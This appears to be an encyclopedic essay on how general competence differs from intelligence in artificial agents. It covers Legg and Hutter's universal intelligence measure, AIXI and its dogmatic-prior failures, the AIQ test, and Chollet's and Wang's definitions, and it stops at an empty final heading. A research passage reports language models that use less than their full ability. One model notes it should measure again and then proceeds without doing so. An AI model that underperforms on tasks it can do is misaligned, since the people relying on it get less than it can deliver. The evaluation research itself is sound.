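# General Competence in Artificial Agents: Intelligence, Knowledge and Control

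## How an agent's competence differs from its intelligence

General competence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Researchers in artificial intelligence often call this ability "intelligence". But success also depends on what an agent already knows and which actions are open to it, and both can change while its thinking stays the same. Some writers therefore treat intelligence as one component of competence. The distinction matters most for comparing very different agents, such as a person, a company and a chess program, or for predicting what happens when one component grows and the others stay fixed.

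### The loop of observation, action and outcome

A bicycle courier delivering a parcel is an *agent* because she receives observations (street signs, traffic lights, the map on her phone) and chooses actions (turn left, wait, ring the bell). The *environment* is everything that turns her actions into new observations and outcomes, including the streets, the other drivers and the customer, who may not be at home. Her *goal*, the outcome she is working towards, is to deliver the parcel before noon. Her *policy* is the rule by which she picks her next action from everything she has observed so far. She need not have written it down or even be aware of it. It might be "follow the map, and where a road is closed take the next turning". Each action changes what she observes next, and she keeps choosing until she has delivered the parcel or run out of time.

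Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) formalized this loop in *Universal Intelligence*. Their agent is a function that takes the whole history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action. With each observation, the environment also sends a reward, a number that signals how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

A simple game illustrates the difference between competence and intelligence. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. "Always guess one" is the best policy, and a player who follows it without understanding why does as well as a professor of statistics. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of throws and one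 head in 32%, so a player who keeps count and switches to "two" then wins twice as often as one who keeps guessing "one". The player who always guesses "one" is fully competent in the fair game, but her winnings there don't show whether she can learn.

### Kralisch's case for a separate word

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They arrived at this definition by collecting psychologists' definitions and keeping what these had in common. In their view, intelligence is the effect of capacities such as planning and learning, whichever capacities turn out to produce it.

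Robert Kralisch, in *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the phrase better describes general competence. Remove an agent's legs and it will achieve far fewer goals in most environments, though it reasons exactly as before. Kralisch doubts that anyone should call it less intelligent. He makes the same point about companies, which people sometimes describe as superintelligent agents already among us. A company can outperform any individual in many domains, but it also acts on the world through a very different interface. It has thousands of pairs of hands, for a start. Until someone has allowed for that, the company's greater success is poor evidence of greater intelligence. (It doesn't follow that companies are *not* more intelligent than people. The comparison just can't settle it.)

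The argument about legs works better against the wording of Legg and Hutter's definition than against the mathematics behind it. Their formal agent is only the function from histories to actions, so the body can be treated as part of the environment. Losing one's legs then changes what the action "walk" brings about but leaves the function the same, and an agent scored over every possible environment would keep its score. But nobody can run that test. Any test that people can carry out uses a particular interface and a limited set of environments, so the agent's legs affect its score.

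Legg and Hutter expected some researchers to object to their definition. They reply in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that it captures what they want from machines, a general and flexible capacity to succeed, and that it can be formalized. Kralisch could accept all of this, since he disputes the name. He even concedes that there may be no fact of the matter about what intelligence is, and that if competence divides cleanly into eight factors, people are free to call any one of them intelligence. But he objects to treating competence as a single undivided thing, because then there is no way to ask what would happen if an agent's processing speed doubled and nothing else changed.

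His own definition of competence is the ability to achieve goals in an environment, and general competence is the same ability over a wide range of them. Achieving a goal means bringing the environment into one of a chosen set of states, usually states it would not have reached if left alone. Four things can vary separately:

- perception, or what the agent can sense;
- actuation, or what it can change;
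- cognitive hardware, the brain or chips on which it computes;
- cognitive software, the procedure that turns observations into actions.

The connections between the four can also vary. As an extreme case, Kralisch imagines an agent with direct control over every part of its environment. It could put the environment into whatever state it wanted, so it would need neither perception nor cleverness to be as competent as possible.

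Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a coarser, three-part division. *Intelligence* is skill at solving problems whose solution the agent does not already have. *Knowledge* is the relevant facts and procedures it can use without new experiments or new permissions. *Control* is the set of actions it can carry out, given its body, tools, access and permissions; the word does not refer here to human control over the agent. The courier needs intelligence to find a way round an unexpected road closure. Her knowledge includes the fact that the side gate stays open until eleven, and a key to the building gives her control. The categories overlap somewhat, since a door code is knowledge that widens her control.

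Kralisch's actuation corresponds closely to Luuk's control, and Kralisch's cognitive software splits into intelligence and knowledge. Luuk has no separate factor for perception, since permission to use a sensor belongs with control, and whatever the agent has already learned through it belongs with knowledge. Computing power is not a factor either, because Luuk compares the intelligence of two systems only when both have the same computing budget. He combines only three factors in his formula, the competence circuit, so an agent that merely runs faster has to count as working under different conditions.

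Two agents can be equally competent for quite different reasons. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, calls robust competence "polygenic", meaning that different underlying properties can ground it in varying proportions. Kepler's skill at predicting the planets rested almost entirely on his grasp of their elliptical orbits. A clerk with a good enough printed table could have matched his predictions for every night the table covered, and someone who saw only the predictions could not have told the two apart.

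### Being able to do something and not doing it

Competence is an ability, and agents do not always use their abilities. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance, which is what an agent does on a given occasion. By competence they usually mean the internal knowledge behind a capacity, whereas here the term also includes control. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who does well on a test by cheating, without being competent, and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The paper observes that people who study language models nearly always use the distinction to question good results rather than bad ones, which they take at face value.

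Bad results can also understate a model's competence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output limits among the factors that affect a model's performance. It describes a base model (one that has learned only to continue text) that could not answer a test about false beliefs in the required format. The probabilities the model gave to alternative completions could still reveal the relevant competence.

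Harding and Sharadin offer a definition that allows for such cases. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports it as saying that a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026) combines this with a distinction between generic and specific abilities. A person may be able to draw a house in general but be unable to draw one right now. If she lacks a pencil, she has lost control in Luuk's sense, and with it some of her present competence at drawing, but she keeps her generic ability.

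In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" for something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A reader who replied to Kralisch's post thought this was close to what Kralisch calls competence and too broad for intelligence. A person with weakness of will may see exactly what would serve her goals and fail to do it. She is instrumentally irrational but may still be highly intelligent. The reader proposed epistemic rationality, the ability to form accurate and well-calibrated beliefs from experience, as a better candidate for intelligence. A system that only observed the world, with no wish or means to change it, could have plenty of this ability. Kralisch agreed that this matched his notion of intelligence well, but he thinks competence is broader than instrumental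 rationality because it includes the body as well as the reasoning.

The objection applies only partly to Bostrom. He defines intelligence as skill at means-ends reasoning, which a weak-willed person may have but not use. He also allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain, and he separates intelligence from final goals, so that a brilliant agent and a dull one could each, in principle, have almost any ultimate aim. However, he may not use the word consistently. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three senses of "intelligence" in his book *Superintelligence*: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a single scale of general cognitive effectiveness, and skill at means-ends reasoning.

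Under the "if it tried" definition, a weak-willed person is competent. That seems right for someone who wastes one afternoon, but much less so for someone who never gets round to anything. Legg and Hutter set such agents aside because, they argue, intelligence without a goal it actively pursues would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. It is probably sensible to measure ability and its use separately.

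Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with toy blocks. They asked eight language models to build the tallest possible tower of two from a set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, so a good estimate took several. In a separate task the models had nothing to do except estimate the height of one block. From the errors they made there, the researchers simulated the tower each model would have built had it used its measuring ability in full. The score is

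(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

If random choice gives towers of 15 centimetres on average, full use of ability gives 17 and the model manages 16, it scores 0.5.

Most models fell short of 1 on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger job. In a harder task that also began with measuring, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" closed only part of its gap. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, when some of the models were already a year old, so the scores don't show how current systems would perform. Poor planning could also explain low scores, because a model that cannot see how the small tasks fit together will fail and look as if it were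 slacking. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, although some tasks needed a nudge in the instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not show whether the agent was pursuing the goal.

Newer systems still choose wrong actions in situations they read correctly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested eighteen systems on 19,663 moments from agents' tasks, such as simulated household errands and customer service. Each system had to say what the agent should do next and, separately, answer factual questions about the same moment, such as whether the last action had worked. In the six systems that chose best, 73 to 85% of wrong choices came at moments where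 the system had answered every factual question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 got all the facts right at 94% of moments, so most of its errors were bound to fall there. Reading the situation correctly still helped a good deal, since GPT-6.1 chose wrongly at about 10% of those moments and at 30% of the rest.

In a cleaner test, the same researchers generated situations in which the facts fully settle the right action. Models that could decide perfectly when given the facts lost 20 to 45 percentage points of accuracy when they had to read the situation and decide at once. A program that combined the models' own factual answers was right 96 to 100% of the time, so missing facts cannot explain the drop. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker version in a small grid world, where the open model gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a move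 was blocked and made it anyway, though the paper gives only three such cases.

These failures are lapses of performance, rather than signs of missing competence, if the model would combine what it knows under better conditions, and sometimes it seems that it would. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) counts how often a model judges correctly that it needs an external tool and then fails to use it properly, and subtracts the cases of the opposite mismatch. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of the language model Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for a version that reasons before it answers. Because these are different variants of the model, the comparison does not strictly show one agent trying harder.

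### What "general" adds

An agent can be highly competent at one task without being competent at any other. Legg and Hutter give the example of Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

The LessWrong wiki entry *General intelligence* attributes the difference to the range of domains that an agent can learn and plan across. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans only over legal Go moves. Telephoning its opponent in the middle of the night would also improve its chances, but AlphaGo has no model of telephones or sleep and cannot learn one. The entry distinguishes generality from human-level ability, since a mind weaker than ours might still learn many kinds of things, and from perfection, since no agent can solve every problem.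 The reader who replied to Kralisch likewise treated generality and level as two axes. AlphaGo is narrow but very strong, and a larger version would play better Go without becoming more general. Many animals have broader abilities at a much lower level.

"A wide range of environments" doesn't specify which environments, and a comparison of two agents can depend on that choice and on the choice of goals. A machine whose only aim is to stay still achieves its aim almost everywhere, so it matters that Legg and Hutter wrote of achieving goals and not of an agent achieving *its* goals. They also describe an enormously complicated environment where doing nothing is a perfect policy, because the environment gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

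The time limit can change which agent ranks higher. In another of the paper's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks with it. A more curious agent spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds, the settled agent leads 90 to 36. Their totals are equal at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads 936 to 900. With no limit on time or computation, an agent that blindly tries every possible solution will eventually solve many hard problems while showing very little intelligence.

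Luuk scores intelligence, knowledge and control from 0 to 1. Under his definitions, each score holds only for a fixed domain and class of goals, with fixed resources and a stated time horizon. A 0.7 for control over a hospital's drug cabinet and a 0.7 for control over a trading account are therefore not on a common scale.

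## Scoring success across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter make "a wide range of environments" precise by taking the widest range they can define, which is every environment a computer could simulate. They add up an agent's success across all these environments and call the sum universal intelligence. It measures general competence because it counts only success.

### Building the score

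The calculation starts with one policy in one environment. An environment here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any history of actions and observations. A policy's *value* in an environment is its expected total reward there.

An agent that runs forever could collect infinite total reward, so the value needs a limit. The usual solution is to discount rewards, multiplying the reward in round *i* by γ to the power *i*, with γ below 1. At γ = 0.95, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead, and whatever γ is chosen, some task requires looking further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. To avoid having to choose a parameter, Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1, so every value lies between 0 and 1.

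They also admit only computable environments, whose probabilities a program can calculate. A fair die qualifies because a very short program can calculate the odds, even though no program can predict the throws. Without this condition, no computer could run the test, and most environments would have no structure for an agent to learn. Infinitely many environments remain, and no known law of physics falls outside the class.

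The last ingredient is a weight for each environment, which depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. If K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The score of a policy π, written Υ, is then

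Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ.

### Why the environments need weights

Nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments, because equal weights would either all be zero or add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give this as their reason for weighting environments. A finite set would allow equal weights, but they would be useless because, when all possible problems of a given kind count equally, every method does equally well on average. This result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

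Learning can improve an agent's overall score only if some environments count for more than others. For example, an agent might see two binary digits and have to predict a third. If all eight possible three-digit strings count equally, two zeros are followed by another zero exactly as often as by a one. Expecting the pattern to continue is therefore right half the time, and so is expecting it to break.

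Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded from the theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply because they weight environments unequally. That is correct, but it means that the ranking depends entirely on the weights. Without them, policies can hardly be ranked at all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Whenever two policies choose different actions, some environment gives one of them full reward from then on and the other none.

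Legg and Hutter take their weights from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, and intelligence tests mark that answer as correct. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but its fifth value is 58.

Occam's razor can fail, as one of the paper's examples shows. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but in this game the player is shot for saying "yes" to that note. A player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer. A game with a special rule for round thirteen takes a longer program than the same game without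 it, so it gets less weight, and the player who saw the pattern scores higher on average.

### What earns a high score

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A learner with a value of 0.5 in each scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. A specialist with a value of 1 in the first and 0 in the others scores higher, at 0.5. If we swap the weights of the first and third environments, the learner still scores 0.4375, but the specialist drops to 0.125. A broadly capable agent's score depends less on the weights, but a specialist in a simple enough environment can still beat it.

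Deep Blue specialized in chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe and so adds little to its total score. It fails in far simpler environments, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner. This learner keeps a table of the rewards each action has brought after each observation, picks the action with the best entry 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A version with a longer memory ranks higher because it can discover patterns, such as that alternating between two actions brings more reward. A version that also looks two rewards ahead ranks higher still. It will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward, because sliding down brings sixteen times the reward of resting at the bottom in the same round. It is unclear where a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialized for human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score very well against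 some learning algorithms.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined some years earlier, has the highest score. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as above. After each observation, it uses the ordinary rules of probability to shift weight towards the environments that made the observation likely. It then works through the possible futures under each hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries unfamiliar actions whenever what it is likely to learn would raise later rewards enough to justify them.

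AIXI has the highest score by construction, because it maximizes the weighted sum that defines Υ, though other agents can score higher in some environments. It cannot run on any computer, since no program can calculate K in general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence but says explicitly that it does not use the score literally.

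### Where intelligence, knowledge and control go

Υ scores only the agent's policy. The body counts as part of the environment, so Kralisch's objection about the legs applies to the informal definition but not to the formula. Some environments give the agent great power over what happens and others give it none. Because Υ sums the agent's value across all of them, it doesn't show how much control the agent has in any one. Finding out what an agent can do with a particular body and permissions requires looking at its value in a single environment.

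Knowledge built into a policy raises its score. A policy that already contains the rules of chess can collect rewards while a blank learner is still finding out how the pieces move, and the formula does not distinguish that head start from skill at solving new problems. Leike and Hutter give the extreme case of a policy that follows a finite table of the actions AIXI would choose in the first *k* rounds, then repeats one fixed action forever. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, and if the rewards after round *k* count for little enough, this policy scores arbitrarily close to AIXI. The policy is computable because the table is finite, yet it solves no problems.

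Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of consequence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent succeeds, provided that it does so across a huge range of problems. This is a reasonable view of competence, but it gives up the idea of intelligence as skill when knowledge is held equal.

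An evaluator who wants to measure that skill has to equalize the agents' prior knowledge separately. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure. To judge a trained model, one would compare it with an AIXI that had received the same training data. The computer scientist François Chollet instead builds a correction for prior knowledge into his measure.

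Υ does not account for computing resources either. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They regard efficiency as important but separate from intelligence. Luuk's condition of equal computing resources would have to be added to the score.

### The choice of universal machine

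The shortest program for a task depends on the language it is written in. Formally, the choice is between universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can each run any program. Each can simulate any other using an interpreter, a program of fixed length, so changing machines alters K by no more than that length. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring long strings, but they matter more for weights, because a 20-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

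Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reverse the ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter showed that a carelessly chosen machine can give very bad results.

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any policy a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent keeps to this policy. Once the agent departs from it, the environment gives no reward from then on, which they call going to hell. They then form a new mixture in which this environment has weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture has weight ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new mixture is a legitimate universal prior (a starting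 set of weights over all computable environments). They call it the *dogmatic prior*.

An AIXI that starts from this prior will do nothing. As long as it obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no experience can shift the odds from 100 to 1 in favor of the threatening environment. If it disobeys, it expects zero in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its overall expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. It therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. For example, if it expects 0.05 from obeying, it will keep obeying even if disobedience would in fact earn 1.

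If the dogma is a policy close to the worst possible, AIXI will copy it for so long that the remaining rewards hardly count. This AIXI's score on an ordinary machine can then be made arbitrarily close to the minimum.

AIXI can also be made to score badly by changing the measure instead of the agent. Once we know AIXI's first action, we can choose a machine for the measure that gives nearly all the weight to one environment, where that action leads to hell and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

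Any computable policy comes within ε of the maximum on a machine that is dogmatic about that policy, so even "do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy. The threat of hell lowers the expected reward of other policies, which brings the maximum down close to the favored policy's expected reward without raising the latter.

These results are consistent with AIXI's place at the top, because they use different machines, and an AIXI built on a given machine still has the highest score on that machine. They do show that the ranking of agents depends on the machine. For instance, Deep Blue ranks below a simple table-keeper only on a machine where chess is not among the shortest programs.

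The bad machines are obviously contrived, but ruling them out as unnatural requires a definition of "natural", which is hard to give. One possible requirement is that the machine can imitate a standard one with a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine meets it, needing only 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction has to include the dogma, but it can also be short, because "do nothing" is a short program. The requirement also presupposes a standard machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

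A poor prior is harder to correct in an agent that acts than in one that only predicts. In pure prediction, the number of mistakes on any computable sequence has a bound proportional to the sequence's complexity, and changing the machine shifts that bound by only a constant. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it can correct a poor prior. But an agent that expects disaster if it deviates from a particular policy never deviates, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Forced exploration would free the agent from its prior, but would also make it take actions that it has good reason to think disastrous.

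### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to giving simpler environments more weight. They treat Υ as a piece of Bayesian decision theory, in which one puts a probability on each possible state of the world and looks at expected welfare. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, that people differ enormously over what it means, and that the universe contains both elementary particles and galaxies. They accept that simplicity can affect how much computation something takes. They also cite Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, which justifies it as a means to an end without assuming that the truth is simple.

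Decision theory offers criteria that need no probabilities. *Maximin* selects the option whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose greatest shortfall from the best available result is smallest. In the three environments above, the learner's worst value is 0.5 and the specialist's is 0. If some policy could reach a value of 1 in each environment, the learner's greatest regret is 0.5 and the specialist's is 1. The learner is the better choice under both criteria, and exchanging the weights doesn't change this.

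This doesn't carry over to the set of all computable environments. One of them never gives any reward, so every policy has a worst value of zero. And for any policy that doesn't randomize, another environment gives no reward if the agent starts with that policy's first action and full reward if it starts with any other, so the policy's greatest regret is the maximum possible. All such policies therefore tie on both criteria. The criteria can rank policies only over a restricted set of environments, which is what Dominitz and Manski want. They suggest that intelligence might consist in specifying a realistic set of possibilities, neither too small nor too large. They admit that someone then has to explain "realistic".

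Legg and Hutter can answer part of the objection. K is exact once the machine is fixed, so the charge of vagueness applies only to the choice of machine, which is still a serious problem. The weights can reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor well, without expressing a belief that the world is simple. Any weights with a finite sum must also shrink towards zero along an infinite list, so environments with extremely long descriptions will get little weight under any such scheme, though the weight need not halve with every extra bit.

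Genewein and colleagues make the stronger claim that the universal prior follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. Prediction based on this prior makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, but that average uses the same prior, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects the prior. The bound on mistakes is a better argument because it holds for each computable sequence separately, simple or not, although it covers only prediction.

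Genewein and colleagues also consider the objection that average success over all computable worlds is the wrong goal for an agent in our world. One could limit the tasks to those of present and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and require strong assumptions of its own. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions a milder remedy, which is to measure complexity relative to some body of knowledge about the world, so that environments resembling ours get shorter descriptions. On balance, Occam weighting seems defensible as a convention for a test, but there is much less support for using it to predict which environments an agent will meet.

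### A version that runs on a computer

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test avoids calculating K by drawing programs at random. If one generates a program bit by bit, the chance of getting any particular program of *n* bits is 2^(−n), so short programs turn up more often and the sampling itself applies the weighting. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. This method saves considerable computation. The C-test, an older test based on sequence puzzles, had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The drawback of AIQ is that the tester learns only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's actual complexity.

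Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight instructions, as their universal machine and added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. They limited each program to 1,000 steps of computation per round and discarded programs that exceeded this limit. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

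They tested six kinds of agent. In runs of 100,000 rounds the order, from lowest to highest, was:

1. Random, which chooses its actions blindly.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps.
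5. HLQ(λ), which in addition adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter runs every score fell, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its richer model takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI's rank therefore depends on the length of the run. Υ does not show this because it sums each environment's rewards over unlimited time. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight, though those runs had only 50,000 rounds.

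The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation, but these are small changes to the only machine they tried. They expected very powerful agents to do well on any machine if the agents could first practise on samples from it, and thought the choice of machine would matter more for limited agents. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic AIXI gets no such practice. So the experiment shows that a sensible-looking machine can give a plausible ranking of five learning algorithms and a random baseline, but not that other reasonable machines would give the same ranking.

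A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), matched the original results well for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but got different values for MC-AIXI. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence then available, though it had several known limitations.

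*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) builds on the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo co-created in the 1990s, but takes a quite different view of the machine, using a language model as the universal machine. Programs are prompts, and a prompt's length is the number of bits needed to encode it under the model's probabilities. The measure adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the running time, which avoids the problem that K is incomputable. The prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough for a language model to produce the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, whereas a bare Turing machine would need a program containing a map of the Mediterranean.

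Hernández-Orallo gave such puzzles to twelve language models, with difficulties calculated on a machine of only 14 billion parameters. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the calculated difficulty predicted well which puzzles the models would fail. The models had to continue sequences, not choose actions, so the puzzles don't test exploration, which a dogmatic prior suppresses. The choice of machine is no longer arbitrary, but only because the machine was deliberately chosen to include human culture, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to keep out of the definition.

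## Intelligence as efficiency at solving new problems

A policy gets full credit in Legg and Hutter's score for knowledge that someone else put into it. Several researchers have tried to remove that credit, so that a high score would reflect how well an agent handles problems it has not met before. They disagree about how to do this, and their definitions can rank the same two agents differently.

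### Chollet's formula

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a program's score on a task known in advance reflects its developers' knowledge and resources, and is a poor guide to how the program would handle anything they hadn't foreseen. Developers who know the test task can write the necessary knowledge into the program, or train it on as much data as the task requires. The program then does well at that task but may be helpless at the next one.

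Chollet therefore separates the system that learns from the program it produces. When a neural network learns to play one game, the training procedure is the *intelligent system* and the finished network is only a *skill program*. Intelligence is the efficiency with which the system turns information into skill:

I = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × [the sum, over curricula C, of p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

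In what follows, "the solution" is the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and Kolmogorov complexity supplies all the measurements of information.

- The *scope* is the set of tasks that the evaluator cares about and that the system is able to learn.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it.
- A *curriculum*, C, is one possible course of practice, with its situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. Only curricula that bring the system up to θ enter the sum, so unreliable learners lose credit.
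- *Priors*, P, are the fraction of the solution that the system holds before practice starts.
- *Experience*, E, is the relevant and new information that the system receives during practice, as a fraction of the solution.
- *Generalization difficulty*, GD, is the fraction of the solution still missing when one combines the system's starting state with the shortest program that was perfect in practice. (Chollet's wording has it as the fraction "explained" by these two things, but his equation gives the fraction they leave unexplained.)

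Suppose the solution to a game is 100 bits long. A fast learner starts with 20 of those bits and receives 30 more in practice, and the other 50 are missing. Ignoring θ and ω, it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slow learner with the same start has to see the same things repeatedly, and each repetition counts as new information until the learner absorbs it. If its experience adds up to 80 bits, it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A program whose developers wrote in 90 of the bits picks up 5 in practice and is missing only 5, so it scores 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05, though it may well play the game best of the three. The knowledge its developers supplied lowers its score both by raising the denominator and by leaving little to generalize.

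A learner needs the missing part of the solution to handle situations unlike those it practised on. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", and must then label −0.1. One of the shortest rules that fit, "true if above zero", gives "false", but the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

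This puts Chollet at odds with Legg and Hutter, whose weights favor agents that assume the simplest rule. Under his formula, a task where the simplest rule keeps working has zero generalization difficulty and adds nothing to the score. That seems too strict, because in many puzzles the hard part is finding the simplest rule that fits, and someone who found it would get no credit.

Chollet also rejects scoring agents over all possible environments. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but at finding the *longest* route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He therefore wants to measure machines on tasks that matter to people, and to compare them with people at a fixed level of skill that both can reach.

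The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate. It also leaves out computing time, energy and risk, which Chollet lists as possible additions. He doesn't present it as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion written as a dialogue, is probably right that the everyday notion of intelligence is too broad to reduce to efficiency at acquiring skills, but that such efficiency is hard to deny as one sign of it.

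### Wang: adapting when knowledge and resources run short

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He has defended this definition since the 1990s. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited processing power and memory, that new tasks with deadlines can arrive at any moment, and that nothing guarantees these tasks resemble what the system has seen. A courier with an out-of-date map who meets a closed road ten minutes before a delivery is due is in this position. She can't check every route, and she has to rely on past experience that may mislead her.

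Chollet divides prior knowledge out of a score, whereas Wang makes a shortage of knowledge part of the definition of intelligence, because a system with a complete and correct method for its task has nothing to adapt to. A program that sorts a list perfectly is therefore not intelligent. Wang also requires computing resources to be limited, a factor Chollet's formula omits. This excludes AIXI, which has unlimited computation, even though it has the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's measure. Wang's definition separates adaptive systems from the rest, but it yields no number and so doesn't show which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent.

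### Luuk's ranked hypotheses

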